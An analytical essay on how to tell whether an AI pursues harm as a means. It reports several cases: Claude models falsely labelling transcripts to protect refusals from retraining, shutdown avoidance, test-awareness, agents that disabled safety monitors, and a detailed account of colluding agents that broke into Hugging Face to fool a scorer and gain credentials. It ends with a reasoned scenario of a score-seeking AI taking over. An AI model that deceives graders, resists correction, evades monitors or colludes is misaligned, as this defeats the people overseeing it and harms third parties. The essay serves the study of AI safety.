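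Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 trials with the standard prompt, but 16.7% with the reversed one. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the models gave the wrong label largely to protect the refusals from being trained away.

When no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. Many of these errors may be innocent, since the written reasoning Lynch and colleagues inspected usually treated an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's errors on the standard prompt from 85.6% to 6.7%. In most of the remaining trials it gave no valid label, usually because it refused to choose.

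The experimenters also offered a harmless alternative, declining to label the transcript. As far as the prompt stated, this would have kept the transcript out of the negative examples just as well as a false label. The Claude models usually declined, but on the standard prompt Opus 4.8 still gave the false label in 16.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. With the consequences reversed, no Claude model gave the false label in more than 3.3% of trials. The models that kept lying may not have realized that declining would also keep the transcript out, or may have wanted to endorse the refusal.

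Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about.

Consequences mattered much more here than in Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios. This may be because the labelling prompt stated the consequence explicitly, while in their scenarios the model had to infer whether its act would succeed.

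### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments depend on the model taking the situation at face value, which Gemini 2.5 Pro often didn't do. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the shutdown, it considered in its written reasoning whether the warning was part of the puzzle. It did the same in 89% of the failures where the instructions had told it to allow the shutdown, though there were fewer of these. If a model thinks that avoiding shutdown is part of the puzzle, its behavior doesn't show what it would do to survive.

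Comparing two equally artificial versions of a test works if the change between them doesn't affect how much the model suspects it is being tested. But Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they might be in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing the situation could change how often this happened. Changing whether the misbehaviour was effective affected the models' suspicions about as much as adding a threat did. A change in behaviour might therefore come from the suspicion rather than the feature the experimenters meant to study.

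Reading a model's reasoning is of limited help. Lynch and colleagues mostly chose their main examples from runs in which the model had not mentioned being in a test, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Training can also make a test useless for studying motives. If a model never blackmails anyone in the test, an experimenter can't learn anything by removing the threat of replacement. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, meaning that none resorts to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues explain that training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios.

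More natural tests may be harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to identify a shutdown trial as a test when it came from a real developer's conversation than from a standard set of tasks. Real incidents are not staged, but they rarely have a comparison case that differs in only one way.

A capable AI that wanted to cause harm would also have a reason to act like one that didn't. If the AI in version (c) suspected that the filter was a test, it could leave the filter alone until the inspectors had gone. So once the tester has ruled out a mistake about output, an attack on the filter is stronger evidence that the AI wants the residents to be ill than leaving the filter alone is evidence that it doesn't.

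## Trained systems that have no explicit plan

Every test of motive so far assumes that the system has a motive, but a trained system may act from something more like habit. Suppose the factory's waste collects in a tank, and a small neural network decides whether to flush the waste into the river or call a lorry to collect it. The network's only inputs are the tank's level and the time of day. Engineers trained it in a simulation of the plant and the town, running it for thousands of simulated years and strengthening whatever it had done in the years with the most output.

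Flushing interrupts production and reduces output by 1 unit a year. But when the network flushed, the residents fell ill, their campaign against the plant collapsed, and the plant produced 99 units. When it used the lorry, the campaign succeeded partway through the year, and the plant produced 60 units. The network learned to flush whenever the tank was nearly full at night.

The network now does what the AI in version (c) does, and output benefits in the same way, but nothing inside the network stands for the river, the residents or even output. The dependence test is about an agent's reason for its choice, and this network doesn't seem to have reasons, so it is unclear what could make the residents' illness a means.

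### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with mental states such as goals when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a measure. It compares two forecasts of the system's behaviour. One assumes that the system acts at random, and the other that it pursues a particular goal with whatever degree of skill fits its behaviour best:

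> score = average log-probability of its actions on the goal forecast − average log-probability on the random forecast

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The random forecast gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of −0.69. The best forecast that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average of −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

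This method treats the network as if it had goals, without requiring anyone to find them inside it. It also accounts for how hard a goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, an agent that reached it perfectly scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have got it there. Similarly, if almost any way of running the plant would make people ill, we learn little from their illness about what the network is pursuing.

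MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects some target only through certain intermediate events, the system scores at least as high for those events as for the target. So if the network can keep the plant open only by making the residents ill, it scores at least as high for their illness as for keeping the plant open. The score will therefore register a harm used as a means, but will make it look as if the harm were an end.

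The measure can also pick up side effects. If each full tank at night is treated as a single choice between flushing and calling the lorry, the network scores 0.69 for both output and illness, because it always flushes. Another network, in a town where nobody campaigns, might always flush because flushing is quicker. It would get the same two scores, even though the illness doesn't increase its output.

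To separate them, suppose engineers fit both plants with a filter that makes the waste harmless. Neither network can now affect the residents' health, so both score 0 for illness. The network that flushes for speed still scores 0.69 for output. The original network also keeps flushing, even though the campaign now succeeds either way and flushing cuts output from 60 units to 59. It still scores 0.69 for output too, because the measure gives a system that always does the worst thing for a goal the same score as one that always does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, on which it would score −0.69. The network's habit of flushing looked like maximising output before the filter was fitted, and now looks like minimising it.

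They accept that a score applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and suggest that watching how a system adapts to interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition uses this kind of evidence, but it is guaranteed to match their definition based on beliefs and utilities only if the system responds optimally to every change. A system acting from habit does not respond that way, so the guarantee does not cover it.

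Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that any such score measures how well a system fits a model that somebody chose. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Many of these goals predict the same moves. Likewise, we could say the network's goal is the residents' illness, their silence or the plant's survival, which is the problem of closeness again. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If we define the "goal" as the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score.

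The difficulty grows when agents respond to one another. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a mouse sees a second mouse walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They argue that modelling such mutual influence soon becomes intractable and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

That conclusion may be right, but it is a smaller problem than it sounds. A forecast that depends on how we chose to describe a system can still be true or false. If we predict that the network will find a way round the filter because it "wants" the residents ill, we will be wrong, and we can find that out. The as-if answer is more seriously limited when two goals have predicted the same behaviour so far, because an investigator who can't yet change the situation can't rule out either one.

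### What training rewarded

A heart's function is to pump blood, and its thumping noise is a by-product, although the heart represents neither. The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan explain such functions through history. Roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because their noise is useful to doctors.

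By analogy, a harm is a means if training strengthened the behaviour *because* of the harm. This applies the dependence test to the training process instead of the agent. If we repeated the network's training with residents whom the waste can't hurt, flushing would earn 59 units a year and using the lorry would earn 60. The flushing habit would die out, so the illness was a means. The network that flushes for speed would develop the habit either way, so in that case the illness was a side effect.

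This answer is attractive because it works for systems that represent nothing and relies on facts that a developer could in principle check, by looking at the rewards or retraining the system. It also excludes lucky benefits, such as the noise that helps the doctor. The residents' illness would be another lucky benefit if it began to help the second plant only after training had finished.

One objection to the historical answer is that an identical system could have had a different history. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing about the town writes an exact copy of the network by hand. The copy flushes at the same times and reacts to a filter in the same way. The historical answer makes the illness a means for the trained network and a side effect for the copy, but this difference doesn't help anyone predict what either will do.

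The answer is also hard to apply to language models, which first learn by predicting human text. This training strengthens whatever improves the prediction, regardless of what the text later causes in the world. For example, a model can learn how poisoners talk from crime novels without ever being rewarded for making someone ill.

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, argues that this imitation made language models fairly human-like. Reasoning models receive further training that rewards chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers, and the commentary argues that this may push them back towards the strange strategies of systems that optimise. The historical answer suits this later training better, because the training strengthens behaviour according to its results.

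A model can carry a habit from training into situations where it is no longer useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigated small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key. When the maze had no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

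Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, fetching the key has a function in the historical sense, even in a maze where it achieves nothing. Nobody has confirmed the conjecture, and a proper test might require retraining the model on text without such games.

### What the system represents

Another approach is to look inside the system for a representation of a future outcome that drives its choice. The tank network has no such representation, but other systems may, even if nobody programmed them to plan. The clearest evidence comes from games.

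Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which processes a position once and outputs a move. The study used difficult puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict, with 92% accuracy, the move the player should make after the opponent's reply.

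A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues tested for use with *activation patching*, which replaces a small part of the network's activity with the corresponding part from a run on a slightly different position. When they patched the square where the player's following move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by about as much as a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching squares that played no special part in the puzzle had far less effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance.

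Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a full plan in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. For each square, a probe could predict from the agent's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from the boxes to the targets. The agent appeared to extend its routes from both ends and drop those that turned out to be blocked. The routes improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

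Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, the agent normally took the short route. They altered its activity at one of its three layers, or stages of processing, to make it represent the long route instead. For comparison, they made random alterations of similar size.

| Layer altered | Agent walked the long way | After random alteration | Agent pushed the box the long way | After random alteration |
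|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random alterations varied widely, but the targeted alterations worked more often than the random ones at every layer. The agent had learned to make forecasts even though its training was model-free, so the foresight test may apply to it.

Much of the evidence about planning in language models comes from rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), as described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), reports that after a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before writing the next line. When the researchers altered that representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Anthropic had guessed that Claude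 wrote the second line of a couplet word by word, without much forethought.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes what comes before so that the word fits. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. Of the five models they analysed this way, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made it do worse, and amplifying the same kind of features in smaller models made them do better. In couplets, though, even the large models seldom shaped the line to suit a rhyme they had already represented. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that altering a model's representation of its coming answer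 also changed the article before it, in all 23 models tested.

A model can contain information about its future output without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict a couplet's upcoming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of trials, but the other models almost never did, because they were still relying on the last word of the first line. Someone using only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the largest Qwen and Llama models were using a plan at the line break.

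A habit can override a correct plan, even one that affects the system's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela's network reached the right move partway through its processing but then proposed another. Its look-ahead had worked normally. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher. But the later layers favoured safe play, and many of the right moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

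If investigators found a representation of the residents' illness in a larger AI that runs the plant, that wouldn't show that the illness is a means, because the AI in version (b) represents it too. Nor would showing that the representation affects the AI's choice, since an AI that wanted to avoid the illness would also respond to it. The investigators would have to make the AI represent the residents as healthy whatever it does with the waste, and see whether it still has any inclination to dump it. This would be the dependence test performed inside the network. The experiments with chess, boxes and rhymes suggest that it might be possible, but none of them involved a harm.

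Failing to find a representation is also only weak evidence that the model lacks one. When Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct an 11-by-11 maze from their model's activity, a simple linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly and a slightly more complex probe identified 75.7%. An investigator who had tried only the simple probe might have concluded that the model had almost no map of the maze.

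### Doing without the words

One could also refuse to call the illness a means. Ward and colleagues report that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", because they encourage us to think of the systems as people. This is good advice for the tank network. We can say that training rewarded flushing, that the valve opens when the tank is nearly full at night, and that people fall ill. If someone adds that the network *wanted* them ill, listeners will wrongly expect it to hide what it did or look for another poison.

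Withholding the words need not leave anyone unaccountable. Ayres and Balkin, for example, would judge the company by whether it took reasonable care.

But careful language can be vague. Ward and colleagues complain that it isn't clear what researchers mean when they write that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive". They think that defining intention in a way researchers can test through behaviour avoids Shanahan's worry, because the word then has a precise meaning and doesn't imply a human mind.

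Their reply is persuasive if people remember the definition when they read the word. Whatever vocabulary we choose, only some systems will find another way to cause a harm after we block the first. We lose nothing by dropping the word "means" for the tank network. For the Sokoban agent, we would need another word for the route it represents and follows, and that word would probably be "plan".

### A harm that helped in training

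The historical answer and the search for representations give different results for the tank network. Training strengthened flushing because flushing made the residents ill, so on the historical answer the illness is a means. But the network represents neither the illness nor anything the illness achieves, so on the representational view the illness can't be a means.

It helps to work out what each answer predicts. Suppose first that the engineers have *frozen* the network, so that it no longer learns, and then that they have left its training running:

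| Change | Frozen network | Network still in training |
|---|---|---|
| A filter makes the waste harmless. | It keeps flushing, at a cost of 1 unit a year. | Flushing dies out, because it earns 59 and the lorry earns 60. Training strengthens any other behaviour that happens to make the residents ill. |
| The residents are already too ill to campaign, for some other reason. | It keeps flushing. | Flushing dies out, because it earns 99 and the lorry earns 100. |
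| The plant gets a licence that nobody can revoke. | It keeps flushing, and the residents still fall ill. | Flushing dies out, for the same reason. |

The frozen network behaves as though the illness were irrelevant to it. The training process responds much as the AI in version (c) would. Training removes the use of poison once it no longer helps, and if a filter gets in the way, training may produce a substitute. It would do so only by reinforcing accidental behaviors that happened to work, and this might take a long time or fail altogether.

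The illness is part of the explanation for why the network has this habit, so the historical answer is right to call it a means. But that history is irrelevant to predicting what the frozen network will do next. An engineer who takes over the frozen network can protect the town by fitting the filter, but one who keeps training it for output has to watch for new ways of making people ill, even though the network has never represented any residents.

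The two answers can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that a language model takes charge of the plant, reads about the closure hearing on its first day, and works out that sick residents won't attend. It represents the illness and acts because of it, but it was never rewarded for making anybody ill. Training may well have rewarded the model for finding whatever would complete a task, and someone who holds the historical view could call the poisoning an instance of this. But the same explanation would apply equally to any other plan the model might have made. For a system that can plan in unfamiliar situations, we learn more about this particular harm from what the system represents than from what it was rewarded for.

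### What a model writes before it acts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. If the model in charge of the plant writes that sick residents cannot attend the hearing, and then calculates a dose, it seems to have an explicit plan. This written reasoning is better evidence of a plan than an explanation given afterwards, because a language model's earlier words affect its later output, so a dose it works out in writing can determine how far it opens the valve.

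But the reasons a model writes down need not be the ones that moved it. Part of its decision may already be in place before it starts to write. Arghal and colleagues tried to predict their model's route through a maze from its internal activity at that point. Their best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the first five moves in exact order 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1%. After the model had reasoned, the figure for the next move rose to 66.5%. The written reasoning therefore probably helped to settle the move, but it didn't start from nothing. (The probe might have been solving the maze itself, though larger probes did not consistently do better. Nor did Arghal and colleagues show that the model used this early information, since altering one layer at a time at the points they probed had no effect on its moves.)

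They also found that the model's representation of the maze, including the goal's position, became harder to recover after the model had reasoned. A probe identified about 75% of the squares before reasoning and 60% after. Investigators who examined a model only when it acted could therefore miss a goal that had shaped the action earlier.

A model may also leave a motive out of its written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme without writing the plan down, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that this kind of planning could let a model scheme without alerting people who monitor what it writes. So far, researchers have demonstrated silent planning in language models only for a word or a line of verse, which is much simpler than a plan to poison a town. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the absence of a stated motive as proof that the model had none.

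A model may also write down a motive that it would not act on elsewhere. Anthropic has argued that Claude resorted to blackmail because it was playing a part in a story. If so, its reasoning may have led to the blackmail in that scenario without revealing much about what it would do in an ordinary office.

Investigators can check a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions, as Lynch and colleagues did when they reversed the consequences of their transcript labels. Investigators can also edit the reasoning itself. They could delete the sentence about the hearing, along with anything that repeats it, and let the model continue from there. If the model no longer poisons the river, the sentence probably made a difference. If it still does, the sentence wasn't necessary, but the motive might still have been present in the activity that produced it.

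## What agent incidents in 2026 show about motives

After a real incident, investigators usually have to infer the agents' motives from what the agents did and wrote at the time.

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, collects cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covered 44 cases when first published in 2026. METR scores each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs.

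These scores measure an agent's knowledge but not its motives. An agent may hide a forbidden shortcut only to get credit for the task, or to protect a longer plan, and it could get the same deception score in both cases.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or seem to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On this evidence, the worst behaviour so far is that of a *reckless agent*, an AI that does serious unwanted harm while pursuing a goal but does not aim at lasting power.

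The 44 cases are not a representative sample. METR took 24 from public documents, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. This may reflect how much Anthropic discloses rather than how its models behave. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the most interesting. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose, and an agent quietly gathering lasting power would be among the hardest to catch.

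METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. This conclusion is compatible with the finding about long-term power, because an agent might start a rogue deployment just to finish a task. The companies were free to redact information or drop out silently, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment.

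METR's count still stood at 44 when The Decoder, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported on it after July. More incidents have come to light since. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. The agents were trying to solve the task that the testers had set, and the Institute found no resulting harm. (It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.)

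According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October that two agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding tasks. Their behavior is harder to interpret because OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for it yet. The company is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. If they do, METR's finding will look less secure, because avoiding oversight helps with almost any long-term plan.

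### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

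The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. The agents were told in the instructions that other methods would not count. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way.

OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

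Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using a forbidden method. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this, rather than stealing answers, was the main purpose of the attack.

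OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

To find out why individual agents joined, the investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that did so in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
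| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they suspect the two motives often overlapped.

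Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One agent that became an important coordinator thought the logs of earlier attempts might contain a new idea even if every attempt had failed.

The agents knew the attack was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise, and several questioned whether it was ethical. One explained why it was carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

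### Three tests and three outcomes

The break-in, the access that the agents gained and the harm to the company come out differently under the tests:

| | Dependence test | Foresight test | Indifference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-in** | A means | Intended | Some agents had qualms, but few acted on them. |
| **Access gained** | A means, and a form of power | Intended | Hard to apply, because access is not itself a harm. |
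| **Harm to the company** | Mostly a side effect | Intended where the agents were sure of it | At least one agent avoided doing further damage. |

The break-in was a means of learning how the scorer worked, because an agent that already knew this would have had much less reason to take part. Later events give this some support. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to ExploitGym's, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. Overall activity also fell after the search found nothing useful about the scorer, but by then many agents had stopped running all at once, for reasons the investigators don't know.

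This conclusion depends on using the agents' own beliefs. An accurate causal model would have no path from the break-in to their scores, but the agents believed there was one, through the check that they wrongly expected. Their mistake also shows a limit to preventing harm by offering an alternative. OpenAI was, in effect, already offering these agents the score they wanted, but they didn't know this, so they still had a reason to attack.

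The access the agents gained counts as power in Carlsmith's sense, since it could help with many goals. Some agents wanted it for roughly that reason. One thought "generic capabilities" might be useful to its peers, although it had no particular use in mind. So these agents did seek power, but mainly to pass a test, and METR's statement about *long-term* power could still be right.

The agents' behaviour when they lost access doesn't settle what motivated them. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. The investigators quote one that decided to wait, one that told the others, and one that assumed the service was overloaded. An agent that valued the access for its own sake would probably have tried harder to get it back, but some of these may not have realised that anyone had locked them out. The same day, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems.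 The investigators don't know what, if anything, the agents used these rights for.

According to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon*, Hugging Face reported that the intruders had gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The agents could not read private files without breaching their privacy, so that loss is very hard to separate from what they were trying to do (the problem of closeness again). Investigating the attack and cleaning up after it also cost the company something, but those costs did nothing for the agents. Their purpose would have been served just as well if Hugging Face had handed over the data. Before the break-in, some of them had requested access to private datasets, not always honestly, and a few had got it.

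The agents almost certainly foresaw that they would expose private data. It is less clear how many thought about the clean-up, so a lawyer might say that they exposed the data knowingly but were reckless about the clean-up.

At least a few of the agents also seem to have given some weight to the harm. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another discovered that it could shut down or delete servers that Hugging Face was using. It held back because of the "huge ethical risks", but carried on with the rest of the attack. A third asked the other agents for permission to email a researcher for data, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering.

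So it would be wrong to call all of the agents indifferent. But they gave up almost nothing by not deleting a server, since deleting it would not have helped them learn anything about the scorer. Nearly all of them carried on when restraint would have meant giving up the search. They may have cared less about the company than about the search, or the concerns they expressed may have had no influence on what they did.

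### Were the agents seeking a score?

*Score-seeking* means pursuing a high score from whatever grades the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. This describes much of what the agents did. They put enormous effort into passing tasks that many of them thought were impossible. At least 20% wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and in the cases investigators saw, their stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but seldom about hiding from people.

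The agents' generosity is harder to explain if each wanted only a high score for itself. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Some of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. But one agent that still had a very large budget also agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. An agent with only that motive would not have done so unless it had given up hope of a high score.

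Training may be part of the explanation. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

This matters for safety because companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor motivated only by its score will report misbehaviour if reporting earns a good score, but one loyal to its peers might not. None of the agents alerted a person to the attack, and only about three to six considered doing so. This is weak evidence about monitors, though, because these agents were taking part in the cheating and nobody had asked them to report it.

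In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes recent incidents in stronger terms, counting *scheming* and the unauthorised acquisition of resources among the behaviours it sees. Scheming usually means hiding misaligned goals during development to serve a long-term plan. The Hugging Face attack did involve acquiring resources and deceiving a grader, but the published evidence does not show a long-term plan.

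Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it treats software as human in an unhelpful way. Investigators can record these events without the word. In October, according to Eurasia Review, three US agencies defined a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone having directed it. This definition doesn't include motives, so two investigators who disagree about what the agents wanted can still file the same report. It also puts a reckless agent in the same category as one that wants lasting control.

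### What the investigators could not find out

Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had to have AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that some malicious and deceptive behaviour was malicious.

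This could bias the conclusions about motives in particular, because such a reader might produce a charitable account like "they only wanted to pass the test". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't run the most useful experiment. That would have been to put the same model in the same situation but tell it truthfully how the scorer worked. If it then submitted its answers and left Hugging Face alone, there would be little doubt that it had attacked because of what it believed about the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

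OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that left out some of the most important questions. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, how training had produced their behaviour, or what they did after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that the agents later compromised more of its own systems. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In September, the Reuters article *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* described OpenAI agents using a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

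### From a high score to a takeover

Some people find the attack fairly reassuring because the agents were preoccupied with a single test and had no secret long-term ambition. An AI like this has little reason to sabotage later safety research or, once it has its score, to care whether people find out what it did. People should therefore get more warnings and more chances to correct the problem.

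Others accept this description of the agents but don't find it comforting. They argue that a sufficiently capable score-seeker would disempower humanity because that is the surest way to stop people from interfering with its score. This would apply even if people were willing to give it a high score, since they might change their minds.

Suppose the AI in the plant example wants only a high reading on the gauge that measures output. The best reading is worth 1 to it and any other is worth 0. If it rigs the gauge, it has a 99.9% chance of success, and the only danger is an inspector. It could instead overpower everyone who might inspect the gauge, which would guarantee the best reading if it worked and leave the AI with nothing if it failed. Rigging the gauge is worth 0.999, so a takeover is better only if its chance of success is above 99.9%.

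A score-seeker would therefore take over only if that were a more reliable way to get the score than either cheating quietly or doing the work honestly. A superhuman system might meet that condition, and better inspections would make it easier to meet because quiet cheating would work less often. If inspectors caught half of all rigged gauges and there was no honest way to get the reading, a takeover would need only a better than even chance of success. ExploitGym's impossible tasks also had no honest solution.

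The argument also depends on when the score becomes final. If someone records the reading at midnight and the AI doesn't care what happens later, it would have to overpower people before midnight and would have no reason to keep them powerless afterward. If it wants the high reading to stand, it needs lasting control so that no one can ever revise it. Both AIs could behave identically in training, where graders rarely change an old score. We can't tell from the Hugging Face agents' behavior which kind they were.

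The argument would be much stronger if the AI also cared about other agents' scores. Suppose that a million copies of the AI each try to rig a gauge, with the same 99.9% chance of success, so that about 1,000 of them fail. Lasting control over the inspectors would save all of those scores. If a failed attempt to gain that control lowered only the score of the copy that made it, trying could help the group even with about a 0.1% chance of success. An open takeover attempt would probably hurt the other copies too, because people would shut them down, but smaller steps towards control might not.

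The Hugging Face agents looked for methods that would work on everyone's tasks, passed on their research when their own runs were ending, and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. This behaviour fits score-seeking least well and is the most worrying for this argument. But the agents were all taking the same test in the same few days, and nothing in the investigation shows that they cared about scores on future tests.

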